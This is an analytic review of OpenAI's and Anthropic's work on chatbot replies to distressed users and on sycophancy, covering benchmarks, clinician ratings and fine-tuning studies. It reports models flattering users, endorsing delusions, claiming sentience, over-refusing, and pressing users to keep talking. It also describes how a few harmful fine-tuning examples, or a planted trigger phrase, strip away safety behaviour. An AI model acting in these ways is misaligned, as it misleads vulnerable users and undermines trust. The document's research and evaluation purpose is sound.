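*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) lists three target areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, called a taxonomy, that describes the signs of such a conversation and the desired and undesired replies. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

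OpenAI used the taxonomies to both train and grade the model. A high score therefore shows that the model learned OpenAI's definition of a good reply, which may differ from what helps a user.

The clinicians were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from OpenAI's network of nearly 300. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general advice.

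Their ideal responses are the closest thing in OpenAI's account to the recovery responses in SaFeRDialogues. But OpenAI did not disclose how many there were or how it used them. They could have been targets for supervised fine-tuning, preferred replies in preference training, or reference answers for a grader. OpenAI wrote only that it "post-trained" the model, which covers all of these methods. It also did not disclose where the training conversations came from, how long they were, or how much ordinary conversation it mixed in.

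OpenAI also did not publish an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the training to see what that part contributed. A developer who wanted to copy the result would not know whether to hire clinicians, write a better taxonomy or collect more conversations.

OpenAI published two sample replies. In one conversation, a user believes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges that he is scared, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down. It then recommends talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor and gives a crisis line number. The reply shows non-collusive empathy but is very long for someone in a panic. It ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question about what frightens him most. In the other conversation, the user prefers chatbots to people. The model encourages human friendships, then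 asks what makes talking to it easier.

### Scores before and after the update

The table combines OpenAI's three kinds of evidence. A language model produced the automated scores by grading replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns show how much the rate of undesired replies fell.

| Area | Automated score, 15 August version | Automated score, 3 October version | Fall in real use since August | Fall from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
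|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 0.273 | 0.926 | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.77 | 0.91 | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | about 80% | 42% |

The largest gains were on the automated tests, where failures fell by about 95 percent for emotional reliance and about 90 percent for psychosis, mania and delusions. However, OpenAI built these two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

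Choosing cases this way also tends to exaggerate improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail at random on one conversation in five, and a developer tests both only on the conversations the first model failed. The first model would score 0 percent and the second 80 percent. Real failures are less random, because some conversations are hard for every model, so the effect in OpenAI's tests was probably smaller.

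It is also unclear what the scores measure. OpenAI's announcement describes them as the share of replies that comply with its desired behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance as the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The second standard is lower because a reply can be safe without being a good one, like plain BlenderBot's unapologetic replies to objections. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about these tests beyond the names of the categories.

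The estimates from real use don't rely on hand-picked test cases, but OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations. It estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) cites a figure of 800 million weekly users from that month, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million people.

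Possible signs of psychosis or mania are even rarer in individual messages, appearing in about 0.01 percent, or 100 in a million. A hypothetical detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the other messages would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of the messages it flagged would be real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

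### The clinicians' ratings

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses, and their assessment was the least favourable of the three, although still positive. OpenAI published only the percentage reductions, so the share of responses that clinicians still found undesirable is unknown. A 39 percent reduction could mean that this share fell from 50 to about 30 percent, or from 10 to about 6 percent.

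The clinicians' ratings don't isolate the effect of the October update, because the published comparison was with GPT-4o, an older model, and not with the August version of GPT-5. Some of the improvement may have come from the earlier change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of responses, which includes agreement by chance. Kappa removes this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

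Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If observed agreement is 74 percent and two clinicians each call half of the responses undesirable, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.48. If each calls only a fifth undesirable, $p_e$ is 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.19. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that clinicians called undesirable, so the true kappa could be similar to the agreement on offensive language in earlier datasets or well below it. A model that scores above 90 percent on the automated tests matches OpenAI's taxonomy much more closely than clinicians match each other.

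### What else changed

Around the same time, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to move sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, give users more access to crisis lines and remind them to take breaks during long sessions. It also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to make some existing goals more explicit.

These changes matter most for the estimates from real use. OpenAI attributes the 65 percent improvement on suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together. A break reminder can't improve a score on a fixed set of test conversations, so the automated tests give a better idea of what changed in the model itself.

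The update seems to have changed more than the handling of distress. The score for harassment rose from 0.653 to 0.706 and the score for exploitative sexual content from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46 to 44 percent, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. OpenAI does not explain these changes, and the distress training may not have caused them.

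The published tests did not measure overcorrection, so a model could pass all of them and still suggest a crisis line to someone who is sad about a football match or talking about their religion.

### An independent comparison of August and October

Kirgis and colleagues provide the best outside evidence on the update. They used Spiral-Bench, a test in which a language model plays a trusting user who is open to strange ideas in 20-turn conversations with the model being tested. Some conversations begin with signs of mania or psychosis, and others with conspiracy theories or speculation about science. Graders record the tested model's good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

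OpenAI gives developers access to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. When Kirgis and colleagues tested this model in mid-August 2025, it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When they tested it again in early October with the same 14 opening messages, it showed more good behaviour than bad. GPT-4o's behaviour stayed roughly the same between the two tests, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change.

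The timing is consistent with the update causing the reversal, but OpenAI may have made other changes after mid-August that explain it. The result also depends on GPT-5's own grading, although two human graders reached similar overall conclusions in the researchers' other comparisons.

Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants paste messages into the ChatGPT website, where GPT-5 showed less than a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was in more trouble. GPT-5 still flattered users more than it disagreed with them. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at hospital, and GPT-5 responded as if this were true.

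### Staying in the conversation

In November and December 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, the successor to the October model, and 13 other models (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). They sent each model the same 30 messages, written as daily messages from a man who is slowly becoming psychotic and suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. Four psychology students rated the replies.

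GPT-5.1 Instant first treated the messages as a possible mental health problem on day 7 and did so consistently from day 21. GPT-4o first did so on day 22. But neither GPT-5.1 Instant nor the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking ever advised the man to spend less time with the chatbot. Both reassured him a lot and presented themselves as his helper, much as OpenAI's sample reply does with "Let's keep talking". ChatGPT's break reminders might partly make up for this, but they appear during long sessions, and someone can become dependent on a chatbot through short ones.

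Advising people to leave can also be an overcorrection. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, told the man to step away on day 3, when he had described only mild experiences, and Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. Claude Opus 4.5 first gave this advice on day 7 and continued to offer emotional support. The study had only one conversation per model, and the man's messages did not respond to the model's replies, so it can't show which approach would have helped him.

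### OpenAI's later work on context

Safety can weaken as a conversation grows longer. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In difficult conversations where users asked for self-harm instructions, the October version was safer than its predecessor, and its safety weakened less as the conversations went on.

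*An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced tests with simulated users who can respond to the model. A fixed conversation can't show where a model's own replies would have led. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, it published scores from these tests for GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, but not for the October version. The three models scored 0.832, 1.000 and 0.985 on mental health, and 0.845, 0.920 and 0.911 on self-harm. OpenAI also noted disparities between its offline tests and its tests with real users, and promised to investigate.

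OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes training for risks that become clear only over time. A question about the dose of a medicine is ordinary by itself but means something else if the user wrote earlier about wanting to die. OpenAI worked with clinicians to train the model to use such signs when it answers. To carry signs from one conversation to another, a separate model writes short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern.

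In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 percent, respectively. OpenAI again left out the starting scores and the number of training examples.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could lead the model to treat a harmless question as suspicious days later. OpenAI checked for effects on ordinary conversation and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That check did not cover the training itself. The work focused on suicide, self-harm and violence, and did not address delusions or emotional reliance.

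### DelusionEval: replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers cut the conversations into excerpts of up to 20 messages. At each user message, they gave the model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They graded the reply and then discarded it, so the next test continued from the original conversation. Anthropic uses a similar method in its tests on suicide and self-harm.

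The earlier replies came mostly from GPT-4o, and many endorsed the user's delusion, so the model being tested often has to continue a conversation that already contains harmful replies. The table shows how often three OpenAI models displayed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 18.5% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| Misrepresents itself as sentient | 18.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% |
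| Expresses romantic interest | 35.2% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| Affirms or praises the user | 64.3% | 88.6% | 61.7% |
| Discourages self-harm | 16.6% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion, but it still praised users in most of its replies to these excerpts. These results do not measure the effect of the October update, because the researchers tested neither the August nor the October version of GPT-5 Instant. They show only that a later OpenAI model did much better than GPT-4o. The improvement could come from the October training, later training or other differences between the models. An OpenAI grant partly funded the study.

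*DelusionEval* also gives some idea of how much selecting cases where a model answered badly can distort a comparison. In the original logs, 86.2 percent of replies in the relevant excerpts showed delusional behaviour. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when it answered the same messages again, the figure fell to 50.3 percent. The rerun lacked ChatGPT's memory and system instructions, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a model could appear to improve a lot on OpenAI's hand-picked tests without much better training.

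Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. When the excerpt was preceded by 350 more messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's figure of over 95 percent reliability, because a reply can fail to discourage self-harm without encouraging it, and GPT-5.4 never encouraged it in the main test. But a user in danger may need more from a reply than that it doesn't encourage self-harm.

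### Lost in Delusion: distress with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues asked whether models overlook distress when it comes with a delusion. They created 30 simulated users from 40 published cases and ran 4,200 conversations with six models. Over the 16 turns of each conversation, the user's distress increased until it included thoughts of self-harm or harming others. In one version the user also had a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was sentient, while in the matching version the user was equally distressed but had no delusion.

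GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 percent of their replies to deluded users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. GPT-5.5 was also less dismissive of users' feelings than Claude, although raters often disagreed on this. Like *DelusionEval*, the study tested a later OpenAI model and no version from before the update, so it can't show what the update changed.

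The open models' failures reveal more about training. When asked to assess the user's distress, the models recognised it about equally well with and without a delusion. Yet OLMo-3-7B suggested outside help at least once during the most dangerous phase in 66 percent of conversations without a delusion and only 22 percent of those with one. Suggestions of help also became less likely after a run of replies that accepted the user's beliefs. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each unchallenged belief makes the next one harder to challenge, but their data show only a correlation.

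Asking the four open models to assess distress before replying did not stop them from confirming delusions. Asking them to look for a delusion and then recommend how to respond did reduce this behavior, but some models were poor at spotting delusions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, wrongly found one in 62 percent of the messages from users who had none.

The researchers suggest that the open models may lack preference data that rewards comforting a user without endorsing the belief. Their paired conversations could help supply it, because the user's distress is the same in both conversations in a pair, but the model should question a belief in only one. They propose using the conversations for supervised fine-tuning but have not yet trained a model on them.

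## Anthropic's training against sycophancy in relationship advice

Comforting a user without endorsing their account of events matters in ordinary conversations too. Someone who asks a chatbot about a fight with their partner may want to hear that the partner was wrong, but the chatbot has heard only one side. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026) reports how often the company's assistant, Claude, was sycophantic toward such users, meaning that it told them what they wanted to hear instead of what was true or useful. It also describes how Anthropic trained two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, to be less sycophantic.

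### Finding and grading the conversations

Anthropic randomly sampled one million conversations from claude.ai, its public chat website, in March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 of these, or about 6 percent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. It left out requests for facts or general opinions.

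Health and wellness accounted for 27 percent of these conversations, careers for 26 percent, relationships for 12 percent and personal finance for 11 percent. Most of the rest fell into five smaller domains, including parenting and spirituality.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the conversations. The grading criteria were whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Staff checked a few grades by hand, using conversations that users had allowed them to read. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may miss the same kinds of flattery, so the true rates of sycophancy could be higher.

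The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38 percent for spirituality and 25 percent for relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. The published percentages imply that relationship advice made up about an eighth of the guidance conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones:

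$$\frac{0.12\times 0.25}{0.09}\approx 0.33$$

Claude often made two mistakes. It agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, for instance by saying that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user, and it helped people find signs of romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. The partner may really be manipulative, but Claude can't know this from one person's account, so it was wrong to sound certain.

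### How much pushback explains

Users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains. Across all guidance conversations, 18 percent of those with pushback contained sycophancy, compared with 9 percent of those without pushback. Anthropic suspects that pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and has only one side of the story.

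More frequent pushback explains very little of the problem with relationship advice, however. If a share $p$ of conversations contains pushback, and the two rates are the same in every domain, the expected share of sycophantic conversations is

$$0.18\,p + 0.09\,(1-p)$$

This gives 10.4 percent when $p$ is 0.15 and 10.9 percent when $p$ is 0.21. The difference is half a percentage point, while the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. Pushback may increase sycophancy more in relationship conversations than elsewhere, or Claude may be more inclined to take the user's side there from the start.

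The doubled rate after pushback is also only a correlation. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged. Claude can fail that criterion only in conversations with pushback, so those conversations can get a bad grade in one more way than the others.

### Turning pushback into training scenarios

Anthropic identified patterns of user pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then used these patterns to construct synthetic conversations about relationships. For each conversation, Claude wrote two possible responses, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave.

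In an invented example, a woman writes that her boyfriend forgot her birthday and asks whether he still cares about her. Claude answers that one forgotten birthday can't tell her that. She accuses Claude of taking his side and lists six other things he has done wrong. One sampled response apologises and says he obviously doesn't love her. The other, which should get the better grade, takes the new complaints seriously, points out that Claude still hasn't heard his account, and asks what happened when she told him she was hurt.

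Her objection looks like the signalling turns in SaFeRDialogues, where the right response was always to accept the complaint. Here the right response depends on whether the objection gives a reason to change the model's answer. Part of it does, because the six further incidents are relevant evidence, and ignoring them would also be a poor response.

Nobody has to write a model answer for this method, but it can only teach Claude to prefer the better of its own two attempts. Suppose a hypothetical model gives a sycophantic response with probability $s$, and the grader simply labels each response sycophantic or not. The chance that a scenario produces one response of each kind is

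$$2s(1-s)$$

For $s=0.09$ this is about 16 percent, and for $s=0.5$ it is 50 percent. Otherwise, the two responses receive the same label and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Scenarios built around pushback that had already caused failures should therefore produce more useful comparisons than random requests for relationship advice. With a finer grading scale, the model could also learn from two bad responses if one was less bad.

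In its description of the method, Anthropic does not explain how it used the grades. They may have served as rewards in reinforcement learning, which the company had said in December 2025 it used for sensitive topics, or marked the preferred response in preference training. The description also omits the number of scenarios and the amount of other training data mixed with them, both of which a developer would need to copy the work.

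### Putting the new model into an old failure

Anthropic tested the new models with prefilling, which Qi and colleagues used both to attack models and to train them. Users of claude.ai can share a conversation with Anthropic by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic searched the shared conversations about personal guidance for ones in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a new model as if the new model had written Claude's side, then graded the new model's next response. Because a thumbs-up also shares the conversation, the collection can include flattery that users liked, which complaints alone would miss.

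Flattery earlier in a conversation makes it harder for the model to change course, as a harmful start does. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving.

Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in relationship conversations. It was also less sycophantic across personal guidance as a whole, and Mythos Preview improved in both respects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

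Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things change between one model and the next. The improvement in other domains is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model might have learned a general habit from the synthetic scenarios, which were all about relationships, or something else in the new model might have reduced sycophancy in every domain. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of Opus 4.7 without the scenarios and run the same test on both.

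The choice of conversations may also make the new models look better than they are, as with OpenAI's hand-picked tests. If some of the original failures came from Opus 4.6, the test contains conversations chosen partly because that model did badly in them. A copy of Claude graded the training responses and another Claude model graded the results, so the new models may have learned what Claude approves of more than what helps people. The stress test measured sycophancy but not needless disagreement, and a model that keeps asking for the abuser's side may harm a user who describes real abuse.

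Other evidence on Opus 4.7 is less favourable. According to a news report on the test results in its system card, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", which the scenarios were meant to reduce. Opus 4.7's sycophancy score on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in simulated conversations, was close to those of earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models. The halved rate may therefore apply mainly to conversations like those in the stress test.

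### The recovery tests of December 2025

Anthropic had already used prefilled real conversations in a December 2025 report on users' wellbeing. One test used conversations in which users had mentioned suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and the other measured sycophancy. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately or changed course.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Sycophancy |
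|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 36% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 91% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | – | 37% |

The 91 percent for Opus 4.5 is a corrected figure. Anthropic first published 70 percent, then explained in the Opus 4.6 system card that this score had come from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. The two versions differed by 21 points, more than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, had the best result on this test, but its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error.

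The sycophancy results are harder to check because Anthropic has described the test in two ways. The December report states that the company used a broad set of older conversations and did not select for bad responses. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes what appears to be the same test as using conversations chosen because the user seemed disconnected from reality and Claude had responded sycophantically. Some of these users believed they had made great scientific discoveries or had supernatural experiences.

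The meaning of the 10 percent depends on whether Anthropic selected bad conversations. If it did, Opus 4.5 continued to go along with the user in nine cases out of ten. If it didn't, some of the conversations may have needed no correction, and a model would have been right to leave them alone.

The system card gives the number of test responses as 260. If the December percentages come from these, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is

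$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{260}} \approx 0.10\pm0.04$$

or about 6 to 14 percent, and the interval for Haiku 4.5 is about 31 to 43 percent. Chance alone would not produce a gap this large, even if several of the responses came from the same conversation and the true intervals are somewhat wider.

The same model recovered in 91 percent of one set of conversations and 10 percent of the other. These percentages don't measure the same thing, because the two tests used different conversations and gave their graders different instructions. The model also has to do different things to recover. If it has handled a suicidal user badly, it can express concern and suggest a helpline without contradicting anything the user believes. To recover after ten messages praising a user's theory of physics, it has to disappoint the user and contradict its own earlier messages.

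Tests that start a conversation from scratch did not reveal this weakness. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, the three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. A developer who saw only these scores would have concluded that sycophancy was nearly solved.

### Suicide and self-harm in later models

Anthropic also tests how models handle suicide and self-harm in conversations where a simulated user reveals more over time. In December, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of these conversations and Opus 4.1 in 56 percent. For single messages that posed a clear risk, the figures were 98.6 and 97.2 percent, so a test of single messages alone would have shown almost no difference between the models.

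Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 includes results from an updated version of the longer test, which are not comparable with the earlier scores. Anthropic tested each model without the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions given to Claude before every conversation on that website. It also tested each model with that prompt, except Mythos Preview, which it had not released on claude.ai.

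| Model | Without the system prompt | With claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (± 13) | 82% (± 11) |
| Opus 4.7 | 44% (± 14) | 72% (± 13) |
| Mythos Preview | 54% (± 14) | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 58% (± 14) | 78% (± 12) |

Opus 4.7 did worst, although it was half as sycophantic as its predecessor in relationship advice. Without the system prompt, it scored 26 points below Sonnet 4.6. Chance would not easily explain that gap, though the wide margins of error imply only about 50 conversations per model. Sonnet 4.6 was also the model that gave in to users in Anthropic's two published examples. Evidently, training a model to disagree with users about relationships does not make it good at helping someone in danger.

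Some of the failures were too specific for general training against sycophancy to fix. Opus 4.8 was less likely than Opus 4.7 to agree with statements such as "everyone would be better off without me", but it more often recommended substitutes for self-harm that lack clinical support and gave wrong information about the confidentiality of crisis lines. It also invited users to come back and presented itself as always available, as the GPT-5.1 models did with the man in Sterna and colleagues' study.

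Before release, Anthropic made each of these problems less common by changing the system prompt, which now tells Claude to be concise and not to ask users to continue the conversation. These instructions do not protect people who use Claude through other companies' products, unless those companies add similar ones. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on users' wellbeing, but that its responses were sometimes too long.

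### Whether warmth causes sycophancy

Anthropic attributes the low sycophancy recovery rates of December 2025 to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, and testers sometimes found the pushback excessive or harsh. It trained Opus 4.5 similarly but adjusted the training to make the model less harsh, and it believes this probably lowered the model's score.

This explanation was made after the fact. Haiku is also a much smaller model than Opus, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison of Opus 4.5 with and without the adjustments. In Anthropic's own simulated conversations, Opus 4.5 scored better than earlier models on both warmth and sycophancy, which is evidence against a trade-off between them. Any trade-off may appear mainly when a model has to contradict what it has already said.

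Stronger evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). They rewrote chatbots' responses from real conversations with people to be warmer, adding empathy, informality and validation while trying to keep the content the same. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that the dataset had 1,617 conversations. The researchers then made warm versions of five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, by supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten responses.

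The warm models gave wrong answers more often to questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." When the message included both an emotion and a wrong belief, the increase was 12.1 points. People who ask for relationship advice are often upset and often have a theory about what went wrong, so they resemble the users for whom warmth increased errors the most.

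Fine-tuning can make a model worse whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer could run the usual tests and miss the change. Asking two of the models in a system prompt to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

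Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disputed this interpretation in October in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argued that the original study lacked the most obvious control, a model trained on the same conversations with unchanged responses. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations and trained three models on unchanged, warm and "adaptive" versions, with the adaptive tone chosen to suit each subject. Training on the unchanged responses was often as harmful as training on the warm ones. It lowered a DeepSeek model's score on school maths problems from 82 to 55 percent, while the warm version lowered it to 59 percent.

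The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and the two models whose size they name have 8 billion parameters each. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on three larger models but not on their 8-billion-parameter Llama, the only one that lost general knowledge after warmth training. Fine-tuning on chat may well damage small models whatever the tone, and leave large ones mostly intact unless the tone is warm.

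Shi and colleagues also found a drawback of warmth in their second experiment. They collected 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of responses to them, one warm throughout and one adaptive. The next table gives scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, with higher scores indicating more honesty.

| Model | Original | Chat data, unchanged | Chat data, warm | Matched data, warm | Matched data, adaptive |
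|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With the chat data, the warm models were more honest than those trained on unchanged responses, which supports Shi and colleagues. With the matched data, uniform warmth made all three models less honest than they were before, and less honest than the adaptive versions trained on the same questions. The test has only 125 items, so the gap for the DeepSeek model could be due to chance. This experiment also had no neutral version. The adaptive data included firm replies to users seeking agreement, so training on it changed what the model said as well as its tone.

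Their sycophancy test can't show whether warmth makes the models more sycophantic, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer 94 to 96 percent of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. Of the fine-tuned models, the adaptive version of Llama did best, but it still gave the sycophantic answer about 90 percent of the time.

Adapting tone is a sensible remedy when a conversation clearly belongs to one category. Shi and colleagues assigned a direct tone to maths, a firm one to requests for agreement and a warm one to emotional support. The woman with the forgetful boyfriend needs firmness and warmth at once, and a developer can't choose between them from the subject of her message.

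## How many examples, and of which kind: controlled comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish how many examples they used to train models to respond to distressed users or avoid sycophancy, so developers building similar datasets need guidance from elsewhere. Several experiments on other models varied the training data or the training method and kept most other things the same. Nearly all of them concern harmful requests, because refusals are easier to grade than apologies or advice. Their numbers apply only loosely to other kinds of breakdown.

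### Training on harmful responses

A breakdown dataset can teach a model the failure along with the recovery, and very few harmful examples are enough to do damage. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They tested the models on 330 other requests prohibited by either company's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that received the worst score.

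| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Training on ten examples cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five parameter updates for Llama. The examples included a standing instruction to do whatever the user asked, but that instruction alone does not explain the result, because the original models still refused nearly everything when given it.

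The loss covered only the answers, so the model was not trained to produce the harmful requests. When the researchers added harmful requests with refusals as the targets, GPT-3.5 Turbo became safer. A model can therefore be trained with harmful text in its context without getting worse, although training it to produce harmful text quickly makes it worse.

This is why the failed turn in a breakdown example needs to be masked. SaFeRDialogues has 6,305 training conversations, so leaving the failed turn unmasked in fewer than 2 percent of them would give the model 100 harmful targets. The effect might be smaller because most of those turns are insults or prejudiced remarks rather than dangerous instructions, but there is no reason to take the risk.

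The recovery response that follows probably would not cancel the harm. With 100 harmful examples in the training data, adding 10 refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8 to 72.1 percent. Adding 100 refusals lowered it to 23.0 percent, still more than ten times the original rate. The refusals also taught the model how to begin its answer to a harmful request, whereas a recovery response teaches it only what to write after it has caused offence and the user has objected.

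Masking does not remove every danger. Fine-tuning on ten examples that had no harmful content but taught the models to play a completely obedient character raised the rate of harmful answers to 87.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 percent for Llama. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions from Alpaca raised it from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Safety weakened most in some categories, including fraud and malware, so a test that covers only a few subjects could miss the damage.

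A model can also learn to be harmful only when a particular cue is present. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with the same three extra words in each request, and 100 refusals without them. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of normal test requests and 63.3 percent of requests with the extra words. The researchers planted this cue on purpose, but it worked like the missing persona that made BlenderBot apologise, and a normal safety test would have shown little sign of it.

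### How many safety examples are enough

An early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), found that a few hundred safety demonstrations were enough to make models substantially safer. It taught models such as LLaMA, an early Meta model without safety training, to follow instructions, and the safety demonstrations made up 3 percent of the training examples. The resulting models were not significantly less capable on standard benchmarks. Too much safety training made models refuse harmless requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones, a form of overcorrection that the paper calls exaggerated safety.

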